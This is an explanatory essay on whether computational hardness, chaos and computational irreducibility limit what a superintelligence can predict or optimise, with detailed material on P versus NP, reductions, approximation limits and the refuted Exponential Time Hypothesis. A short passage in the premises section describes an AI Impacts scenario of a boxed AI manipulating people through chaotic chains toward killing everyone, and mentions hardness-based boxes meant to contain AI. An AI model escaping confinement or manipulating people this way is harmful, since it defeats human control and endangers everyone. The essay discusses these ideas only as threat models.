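# Whether computational hardness, chaos and computational irreducibility limit what any intelligence can predict or optimise

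## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Computational hardness, chaos and computational irreducibility are obstacles to working out an answer, even for someone who knows the rules that govern the problem. A problem is computationally hard when every method of solving it takes an impractical number of steps on some inputs of moderate size. Chaos is sustained sensitivity to starting conditions in a bounded deterministic system, so that nearby starting points soon lead to very different states. A process is computationally irreducible, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, when nobody can find its outcome substantially faster than by running it step by step. Several writers on advanced AI argue that one or more of these obstacles limit what any intelligence can predict or optimise. If they are right, a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field, would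 be less powerful than many people fear or hope.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes one version of the claim in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei lists factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data and "intrinsic complexity". As an example of intrinsic complexity, Amodei cites the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under each other's gravity, and writes that even incredibly powerful AI "could predict only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system" than today's humans and computers. A footnote explains that small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only a little. Amodei also guesses that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, so the claim does not come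 from a general scepticism about AI.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They start from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore be certain of the future. They reply that nobody ever knows the exact positions, and that with approximate starting data, nobody can reliably forecast a chaotic system for more than a limited time. They describe such tasks as having a low ceiling, and write that "even unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill when interacting with the world." A companion page from AI Impacts, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), illustrates the idea with games. Humans already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and machines have outplayed the best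 humans at chess since 1997, but nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead in pinball.

Both of these arguments rest on chaos rather than on hard computational problems. Keith Adams (2026) argues from hardness in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investment firm's blog. Adams holds that hardness, unlike "intelligence", has a technical definition, and that any AI faces hard problems just as humans do. Adams suggests that engineers could even use such problems to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape".

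The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes an older variant of the argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as able as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 (√2) times as able as the team, or about 70% as able as the machine itself, so runaway self-improvement would stall.

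### The argument in premises

Put together, the versions come to something like this. After each step stands the question that decides how much it is worth.

1. Some tasks are hard for every algorithm, an algorithm being a finite recipe of exact steps that a person or a machine can follow. Do fast methods for these tasks really not exist, could new mathematics turn one up, and are there processes that truly lack a shortcut?
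2. A reasoner of any intelligence runs algorithms on finite hardware and finite data. How far do more hardware and better data stretch a prediction, for instance a weather forecast?
3. Power over the world requires success at some of those tasks. Are the problems that people meet in practice as hard as the worst ones on paper, and can a planner steer a system, or plan around it, without predicting it?
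4. Therefore there is a ceiling on the power of any reasoner. How much advantage does the ceiling leave to a more capable reasoner over its rivals?

Premise 2 looks the safest. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, covers any machine that works on the same principles as present computers. Adams stresses that it classifies problems by every possible method of solution, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The premise does assume that an ordinary computer could in principle simulate anything that brains and physical processes do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this a widely accepted conjecture in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, but note that the physicist Roger Penrose dissents and has proposed that consciousness may involve physics beyond computation.

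The bare conclusion is also hard to dispute. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, say that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They list limits from physics, ignorance of the present state, complexity theory and logic. But they add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a given feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, is possible. The limits may still be far above anything humans can do.

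The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports it by arguing that more computing power greatly helps with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but that most real decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. AI Impacts connects the point to takeover scenarios. In one story, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and the chain of events ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could foresee all the chaotic links in such a plan. AI Impacts grants that few people base their case on this story, but suggests more modestly that precise long-term manipulation gets harder if some human reactions are unpredictable.

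Critics accept that chaos limits prediction but reject the conclusion drawn from it. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that a sensible user would ask an AI for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* grants that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that the limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity. Gwern, who sets out the complexity version of the argument in eight steps, also rejects its further assumption that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. The critics seem right at least that premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because it is a claim about what power consists of, which no theorem about algorithms or chaos can prove.

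### Running time, P and NP

The exact meaning of "hard" in premise 1 depends on running time, which is the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes as a function of the size n of its input. Polynomial running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential running time grows like 2ⁿ, so it doubles whenever n goes up by one. The table compares the two for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

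| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 0.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps the 2ⁿ algorithm much less than the n³ algorithm. With a computer a million times as fast, the n³ algorithm can handle inputs 100 times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm can only go from n = 50 to about n = 70.

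P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers an algorithm can check in such time, given a proposed solution. Route planning shows the gap between the two. Ask whether some round trip through 100 given cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Anyone who receives a proposed trip can add up the distances and check it in moments, but finding one may mean searching through an astronomical number of orderings. (Asking for the shortest trip of all is an optimisation problem. Repeating the yes-or-no question with different distances finds the length of that trip.)

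The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT: deciding whether true/false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each naming at most three variables or their negations. Here is a small instance, an instance being one particular input to a problem. It has four variables, A, B, C and D, and three conditions, which logicians call clauses:

- A or B or C
- not A or not B or D
- B or not C or not D

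A solution must make at least one item in every clause true. Setting A to true and the rest to false works: A satisfies the first clause, "not B" the second and "not C" the third. Setting A and B to true and D to false fails the second clause, whatever C is. Each clause excludes two of the 16 possible assignments, and no assignment is excluded twice, so ten solutions remain. The puzzle is easy with so few clauses, but it can become hard with hundreds of variables and thousands of clauses, where satisfying one clause can break another. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese newspaper report, likens the variables to switches and says that ten of them allow about 1,000 settings, while a few hundred allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever algorithms avoid trying every setting, but nobody has found one that solves all instances in polynomial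 time.

A problem is NP-hard when it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of NP. Examples include 3-SAT, finding the shortest round trip, and choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. A fast general method for any of these would yield one for the others, even though the problems look unrelated.

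The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. It was still open in late November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). Days earlier, Scott Aaronson had reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that AI had proved an algebraic analogue, which researchers had long regarded as a "warmup" for P versus NP. Most specialists expect that P differs from NP, and the complexity version of premise 1 relies on that expectation.

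It is possible to prove a statement about every possible algorithm, even though there are infinitely many of them. A comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) cites as a precedent the simple proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A proof that P differs from NP, which is still missing, would establish the same sort of statement, but only about polynomial-time algorithms.

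Even that proof would establish less than people who use the argument sometimes suggest, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. An algorithm's worst-case running time is its time on the hardest input of a given size, while its average-case running time is its typical time on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The two can differ greatly. For example, the basic form of quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if they are in the least favourable order. How long it takes in practice depends on the lists a user actually has.

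*10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that if P differs from NP, no one, not even a superintelligence, can run a deterministic algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Yet it concludes that complexity theory has no practical implications for the bounds on AI. That may be too strong as a general claim, but it fits the fact, noted in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), that good tools often solve, or come close to solving, the instances of such problems that people meet in practice.

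### Three kinds of shortage

The argument combines three claims, about computational hardness, chaos and computational irreducibility. They are easy to confuse because in each a more intelligent reasoner seems to gain little, but they differ in what the reasoner lacks.

The clauses of a large 3-SAT instance contain all the information needed to solve it, but the search takes too much computing time.

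Predictions of a chaotic system are limited by how precisely its present state is known. Heninger (2023) calculates this limit for pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Calculating a bounce takes little computation, so a faster computer does not help. Measuring the ball's position five times as precisely would extend the prediction by one bounce. Heninger and Johnson call this logarithmic returns, meaning that each additional bounce predicted requires multiplying the precision by the same factor, until thermal and quantum effects prevent further improvement.

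An irreducible process has no shortcut for predicting it, even when the predictor has complete information and enough computing time. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update in steps by one fixed rule about their neighbours, an observer may know the rule and the starting grid exactly and be able to compute each step almost instantly. If the automaton is irreducible, the observer must still work through roughly all the earlier steps to reach step one million. For a single planet circling a star, by contrast, an equation gives the position a thousand years ahead about as easily as tomorrow's. A modern computer can easily run a million simple steps, so a missing shortcut matters mainly when the computer cannot run the process faster than nature does. Genewein and colleagues separately list a similar limit, which is that an experiment has to run in real time where simulation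 is not precise enough, as it may not be for organisms or economies.

Better mathematics could in principle make up for a shortage of computing time, because someone may find a faster algorithm for a problem thought to be hard. 许 reports that an OpenAI model recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP which holds that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, by showing that a more efficient method exists. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time methods that solve every instance of 3-SAT, but not fast methods for particular kinds of instance. Better mathematics might also reveal a shortcut through a process that only looks irreducible, unless someone has proved that none exists.

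Intelligence cannot make up for missing information, because no mathematical reasoning can recover digits that no instrument recorded. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) treats chaos and Gödel's theorem as joint limits on any algorithmic agent. Under Gödel's theorem, no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. But the limit from chaos would remain even for a reasoner that could prove them all. Such a reasoner could still make better use of the data it has. Heninger and Johnson grant that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its particular course is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns there that humans have missed.

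## What does NP-hardness rule out, if P differs from NP?

If P differs from NP, no deterministic algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Such problems are common in planning and design, from timetables to chip layouts. The Cook–Levin theorem, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin found independently in the Soviet Union, explains how so many different problems can be equally hard. It states that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any instance of any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula that has a solution exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore provide one for every problem in NP.

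### How hardness spreads

The proof turns checking a solution into a formula. Every problem in NP has a checking algorithm, which takes an instance and a proposed solution, runs for some polynomial number of steps T, and accepts or rejects. The contents of the checker's memory after each step form one row of a table, with T rows of about T cells. Each cell has a few true/false variables that record which symbol it holds. Clauses then force the first row to contain the instance, each later cell to follow from the cells just above it by the checker's rules, and the last row to show that the checker accepts. The part of the first row that holds the proposed solution stays free. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution would make the checker accept.

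Each clause involves only a few neighbouring cells, so the formula grows in proportion to T². If a checker needs 10,000 steps to add up the distances in a round trip, the table has 100 million cells, which is large but far fewer than the number of possible trips. A clause that is too long can easily be split by adding a new variable z, so that "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or z" and "not z or c or d".

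Complexity theorists call such a translation a reduction, and a chain of reductions from 3-SAT can prove that problems seemingly unrelated to logic are hard too. One such problem is independent set. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are linked by edges. An independent set is a group of vertices no two of which share an edge, such as a group of radio transmitters that do not interfere with each other. The problem is to decide whether a graph has an independent set of at least k vertices.

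Take the three-clause formula from the previous section:

1. A or B or C
2. not A or not B or D
3. B or not C or not D

The graph has one vertex for each of the nine items. Nine edges link the three vertices within each clause to each other. Five more link every item to its direct contradiction in another clause: A in clause 1 to "not A" in clause 2, each of the two Bs to "not B", C to "not C", and D to "not D". The problem is then to decide whether this graph, with 14 edges in total, has an independent set of three vertices.

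Such a set can contain only one vertex from each clause, because the vertices within a clause all share edges. It also cannot contain both an item and its negation. So any independent set of three vertices gives one item from each clause, and these items can all be true together. For example, C from clause 1, D from clause 2 and B from clause 3 share no edges, and setting B, C and D to true satisfies the formula whatever A is. Conversely, any solution to the formula gives an independent set of three vertices. The earlier solution, with A true and the rest false, makes A, "not B" and "not C" true, and those three vertices share no edges.

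For a formula with m clauses, the graph has 3m vertices, and the question is whether it has an independent set of size m. Building the graph takes one comparison for each pair of vertices, so a fast algorithm for independent set would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The size of the largest independent set equals the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, so it is smaller than m if the formula has no solution. For example, every assignment fails exactly one of the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", so the largest independent set in their graph has three vertices.

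In the nine-vertex graph, the six vertices outside an independent set of three together touch all 14 edges. Finding the smallest group of vertices that touches every edge, the vertex cover problem, is therefore also NP-hard.

Reductions can also turn a faster algorithm for one problem into faster algorithms for others. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the algorithms behind the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis yield similar improvements for independent set and vertex cover, though apparently not for several variants that require the chosen vertices to form a connected subgraph.

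### Brute force, smaller bases and quantum search

Brute force tries all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables. A millionfold increase in computing power adds about 20 variables from any starting point, as in the earlier step from 50 to 70, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. A machine that tests a billion billion assignments a second could try every assignment to about 85 variables in a year. A million such machines running for a million years could do the same for about 125.

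Better algorithms can help a good deal more than better hardware. A clause with three variables excludes one of their eight possible settings, so a search that picks a clause and tries only the other seven settings needs at most 7^(n/3) trials, or about 1.91ⁿ. The best methods lower the base much further. One of them, PPSZ, goes through the variables in random order. If the clauses already force a variable's value, it sets that value, and otherwise it picks a value at random. It repeats this process many times. *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) showed that a version of this method solves 3-SAT in about 1.308ⁿ steps. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (2026) set a record of 1.30703ⁿ, which improved on the previous record in the eighth decimal place.

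The smaller base matters a great deal at 100 variables but makes little practical difference at 1,000. The table leaves out constant and polynomial factors and is based on a speed of a billion steps a second.

| Method | Steps | Time at n = 100 | Steps at n = 1,000 | Variables added by a machine a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2ⁿ | 40 trillion years | 10³⁰¹ | 20 |
| PPSZ | 1.307ⁿ | 7 minutes | 10¹¹⁶ | 52 |
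| Quantum search | 2^(n/2) | 13 days | 10¹⁵¹ | 40 |
| Quantum search combined with PPSZ | 1.143ⁿ | under 1 millisecond | 10⁵⁸ | 103 |

Gains of this size are uncommon. For subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, the best known running time had been about 2^(0.5n) since 1974. OpenAI's AI-written release of October 2026 reduces it to 2^(0.49n), according to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). This is a real theoretical advance, but a millionfold increase in computing power would let the new method handle only about 41 more numbers in the same time, compared with about 40 for the old one.

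The quantum rows are based on an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all N candidate solutions at once, but a measurement returns only one of them. The probability of getting a particular candidate is the square of a quantity called its amplitude. At the start every amplitude is 1/√N, so measuring immediately would be a random guess. Each step of Grover's algorithm raises the correct candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N, so a measurement after roughly √N steps is very likely to return the correct answer. For a million candidates, that takes about 785 steps, compared with half a million on average for an ordinary search.

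Grover's algorithm cuts the number of steps in a brute-force search to its square root, which is a large reduction but still leaves an exponential number. On its own, the algorithm doubles the number of variables that brute force can handle, and it is slower than PPSZ on an ordinary computer. It also gains little from running in parallel, because a million quantum computers sharing the search finish only a thousand times sooner, which is again enough to handle 20 more variables.

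Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm that only tests candidates can beat the square-root speedup. A fast algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the formula, and nobody has found a way to do that for NP-hard problems in general. This failure is evidence, but not proof, that no fast quantum algorithm exists. At the top of the blog that carries *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson, who works on quantum computing, reminds readers that quantum computers won't solve hard problems by trying all solutions in parallel.

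### Does settling for "good enough" help?

Few planners need a perfect answer, and for some problems, looking for a nearly perfect one works very well. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explains that for other problems, finding a suitably good approximate solution is no easier than finding the best one.

Suppose the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible of a 3-SAT formula in which each clause has three different variables. A random assignment fails a given clause only when all three of its literals are false, which happens with probability 1/8. Random guessing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and a simple deterministic algorithm always satisfies at least that fraction. The algorithm's approximation ratio, the fraction of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach, is thus at least 7/8.

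Nobody can guarantee more in polynomial time unless P = NP. The argument starts from the 1992 PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which says that any mathematical proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few letters at random positions will catch a false claim with 99% probability. The number of letters the checker reads stays the same however long the proof is.

Spot-checkable proofs imply that some maxima are NP-hard even to approximate closely. When the claim being checked is that a formula has a solution, the checker's random choices lead to only polynomially many possible spot checks. We can treat each letter of the rewritten proof as a variable and write each spot check as a small set of clauses. If the formula has a solution, some proof passes every spot check, so some assignment satisfies all the new clauses. If it has none, every would-be proof fails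 most of the spot checks, so every assignment fails at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses. An algorithm that could estimate closely enough how many clauses can be satisfied together would distinguish these cases and so solve the original NP-hard problem exactly.

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of satisfied clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for 3-SAT formulas that have a solution. Guessing at random satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, but a polynomial-time method that always satisfied 88% in such formulas would prove that P = NP.

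Reductions carry the gap to other problems and can widen it. In the graph built from a formula, the size of the largest independent set equals the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together, so a gap between 1 and 7/8 carries over unchanged. A bigger graph widens the gap. Its vertices are lists of six vertices from the old graph, and two lists are linked if they contain linked vertices at the same position. This raises the size of the largest independent set to the sixth power, so the gap is now between 1 and (7/8)⁶, about 0.45. A method that always found an independent set at least half as large as the best one would therefore solve 3-SAT. Longer lists rule out a guarantee of any other fixed fraction.

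### Max-Cut and the Unique Games theorem

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A simple greedy method cuts at least half of the edges. The 1994 algorithm of Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum cut, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as the only substantial improvement on the greedy method's guarantee.

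Their algorithm first solves an easier, geometric problem. It assigns each vertex an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions, and turns the arrows so that those of linked vertices point as far apart as possible. An edge whose arrows form an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 when they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming quickly finds the arrangement with the highest total score, which is at least the size of the best cut. The algorithm then divides the space with a random plane through the origin and groups the vertices by which side their arrows fall on. The plane separates two arrows with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians.

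In a triangle, the three arrows are 120 degrees apart, so each edge scores 0.75 and the total is 2.25. The random plane separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it cuts two edges on average, which is the most any division can cut. The ratio of the separation probability to the score is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, giving a ratio of 0.878.

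For a long time nobody knew whether this number was a real limit. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) recount in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that standard techniques had shown only that exceeding 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture as a way to close such gaps.

A unique game consists of variables that each take one of R values, and constraints on pairs of variables in which the value of one fixes the value of the other. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) states this definition in terms of labels on a graph. For example, the variables could be the times on a wall of clocks, with R = 12, and the constraints could be notes such as "clock 5 is three hours ahead of clock 9". If all the notes are correct, the puzzle is easy. A solver can guess the time on one clock, work out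 the others from it, and try another time if the notes clash. This takes at most 12 guesses for each connected group of clocks. But if 1% of the notes are wrong and nobody knows which, errors build up along every chain of notes. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all constraints can hold together from games in which almost none can.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that 0.878 is optimal if the conjecture holds. Their theorem, stated in another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, uses the same pairs of numbers as the algorithm's analysis. For one such pair, the conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose best cut contains about 84.5% of the edges from graphs whose best cut contains about 74.2%, a ratio of about 0.878.

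When Khot won a major prize in 2014, Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that the unique games conjecture, unlike P ≠ NP, had no firm consensus behind it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by its AI. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the result as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. For any chosen tolerances, it turns satisfiable formulas into games in which nearly all constraints can hold at once, and unsatisfiable formulas into games in which nearly none can. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". OpenAI's release includes a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

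The Max-Cut limit does not depend on that route alone, because the same release contains a direct proof that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard. For vertex cover, a simple method repeatedly picks an edge with neither end chosen yet and takes both ends. It never uses more than twice the minimum number of vertices. The release also contains a direct proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, which was previously known only for factors below √2, or about 1.41.

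Human researchers found a related result at almost the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers hurried to publish it amid rumours of OpenAI's proof. In their paper, Fei and colleagues prove that even when three colours are enough to give linked vertices in a graph different colours, finding a colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard. Exam timetabling has this form, with time slots as colours. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a timetable with at most a thousand slots, even if three would suffice.

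These theorems limit only what an algorithm can guarantee for every input. The 0.878 limit, for example, applies to the least favourable graphs. If the best cut contains 99% of the edges, the Goemans–Williamson method finds one with about 94% on average. Xie notes that the exponent of the reduction's running time and the number of possible values both grow like a tower of powers as the tolerances shrink. A modest 3-SAT formula can therefore become a game far too large for any computer to store, so the reduction gives little reason to think that unique games of ordinary size are hard.

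### Problems that approximate well

We can't tell from NP-hardness alone how well a problem can be approximated. The knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag, is NP-hard, yet a polynomial-time algorithm gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Suppose there are 100 items, each of which fits in the bag by itself, and we accept a loss of 1%. The algorithm first rounds each value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest value. This lowers the value of any selection by at most 100 ten-thousandths, or 1%, of the largest value. The best selection is worth at least the largest value, so the loss is at most 1% of the optimum. After rounding, there are at most about a million possible totals. The algorithm then goes through the items one by one and records the lightest selection that reaches each total. This takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth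 of a second on the computer from the table, whereas brute force would try 2¹⁰⁰ selections. Reducing the loss to 0.1% would take only ten times as many steps.

How hard it is to find a nearly shortest route depends on which distances are allowed. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method guarantees a round trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. But if the cities are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s how to get within any chosen percentage of the shortest in polynomial time. Arora's method divides the map into nested squares and lets the route cross each border only at a few fixed points, which leaves few enough combinations to search. The running time rises steeply as that percentage shrinks.

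| Problem | Guarantee in polynomial time | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying clauses with three variables each | 7/8 of the maximum | any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | about 0.878 of the maximum | any fixed fraction above that ratio |
| Vertex cover | at most twice the minimum | any fixed factor below 2 |
| Colouring a graph that needs three colours | slightly fewer colours than the fifth root of the number of vertices, for large graphs | any fixed number of colours |
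| Knapsack | within any chosen percentage | the exact optimum |
| Round trip on a flat map | within any chosen percentage | the exact optimum |

If P differs from NP, there are firm limits on what a reasoner of any intelligence can guarantee for the first four problems. For the last two, NP-hardness rules out only guaranteeing an exact optimum, and few people would place much value on the last tenth of a percent.

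### Limits that would survive P = NP

All of this depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the results in OpenAI's October release brings us closer to settling the question. Some limits hold whether or not P equals NP.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when given more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. One task that shows this is to take the text of a program, n characters long, run the program on its own text for n³ steps, and output the opposite of its answer, or "yes" if it has not finished by then. A computer can do this in slightly more than n³ steps. No program can do it in n² steps, because such a program, given its own text, would finish within the limit, and the correct output would then be the opposite of the one it gave. (A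 short program might run out of time because simulating it takes extra steps, but adding blank lines at the end makes n as large as necessary.) The same argument with 2ⁿ in place of n³ shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The task in that proof is artificial, but some natural problems are at least as hard. One is deciding which side wins with perfect play from a given chess position on an n × n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this takes exponential time in the worst case, even if P = NP, as long as no rule ends long games in a draw. The result does not apply to real chess, which has a single board size and a finite number of positions. Chess programs can also beat every human without playing perfectly, so a theorem about perfect play is little help in predicting who would win a contest.

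For other problems, no amount of time is enough. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible.

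Undecidability also arises outside questions about programs. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI's October release contains a proof of the same result for fractions. But as with NP-hardness, undecidability rules out only a method that works for all cases. Engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop, and anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it.

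### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances, not of any single instance, and describes how the work of solving them grows with their size. A single instance has a definite answer, so some program solves it at once by printing that answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. The same is true of any fixed size. For example, there are finitely many 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and no repeated clauses, so a table could in principle list all the answers, although it would be far too big to build.

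P ≠ NP would not even establish that the running time grows exponentially. A running time of n^(log₂ n) is not polynomial, so P ≠ NP is compatible with a 3-SAT algorithm that fast. For 100 variables, it would take about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or five and a half hours at a billion steps a second. Claims that NP-hard problems take exponential time need a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has now been refuted. Likewise, a slower growth rate does not show that an algorithm is faster at a particular size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that the new bound on its own does not show whether the algorithm beats older ones at any size that a person could write down.

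Strictly speaking, P ≠ NP excludes only fast deterministic algorithms that are always right. It also leaves open the possibility of fast randomised algorithms that rarely err. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist for NP-hard problems, because they expect randomness to speed up computation by at most a polynomial factor.

The largest question NP-hardness leaves open is whether typical instances are hard. Even if P ≠ NP, an algorithm could solve all but a tiny fraction of the instances of every size in polynomial time, as long as it failed or needed more than polynomial time on the rest. The success of practical 3-SAT programs is therefore no evidence against P ≠ NP. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on nearly every randomly chosen instance, and nobody has derived such hardness from P ≠ NP alone.

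## Can new mathematics overturn a hardness assumption?

New mathematics overturned a hardness assumption in October 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computer scientists had relied on ETH for hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems. So far the refutation has not made any actual problem easier to solve. A month later, systems at the same two companies proved a different hardness conjecture that dated from the 1970s.

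### What ETH and SETH claimed

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT but allow ones that are only slightly slower. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than 0.

Brute force takes 2ⁿ steps. A 1985 algorithm described in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) takes about 1.618ⁿ, and the PPSZ method takes about 1.307ⁿ. Under ETH, the base of the exponential could keep falling, but only towards some limit above 1. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, refuting ETH requires an algorithm with running time 2^(cn), up to polynomial factors, for every c above 0, and the algorithm can be different for each c.

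The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k variables. It states that for every ε above 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). As k grows, the base of the best possible running time would therefore approach 2, making brute force nearly optimal. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

ETH was useful because reductions extend it to other problems. The reduction in the previous section turns a formula with m clauses into a graph with 3m vertices. A technique called sparsification splits any 3-SAT formula into a family of formulas with only a few clauses per variable, so m can be a fixed multiple of the number of variables. If someone could then find the largest independent set in time 2^(cN) on N vertices for every c above 0, the same would hold for 3-SAT, and ETH would be false. ETH therefore implies that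 finding the largest independent set takes exponential time.

SETH had consequences even for problems in P. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other. For two texts of n letters each, the textbook method takes about n² steps, or a trillion when n is a million. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed in 2015 that a method taking n^1.99 steps would refute SETH, which discouraged people from looking for one.

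The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed several of these assumptions, including SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought that computer scientists would "not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". Ten years later, AI had refuted SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

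### How the refutation works

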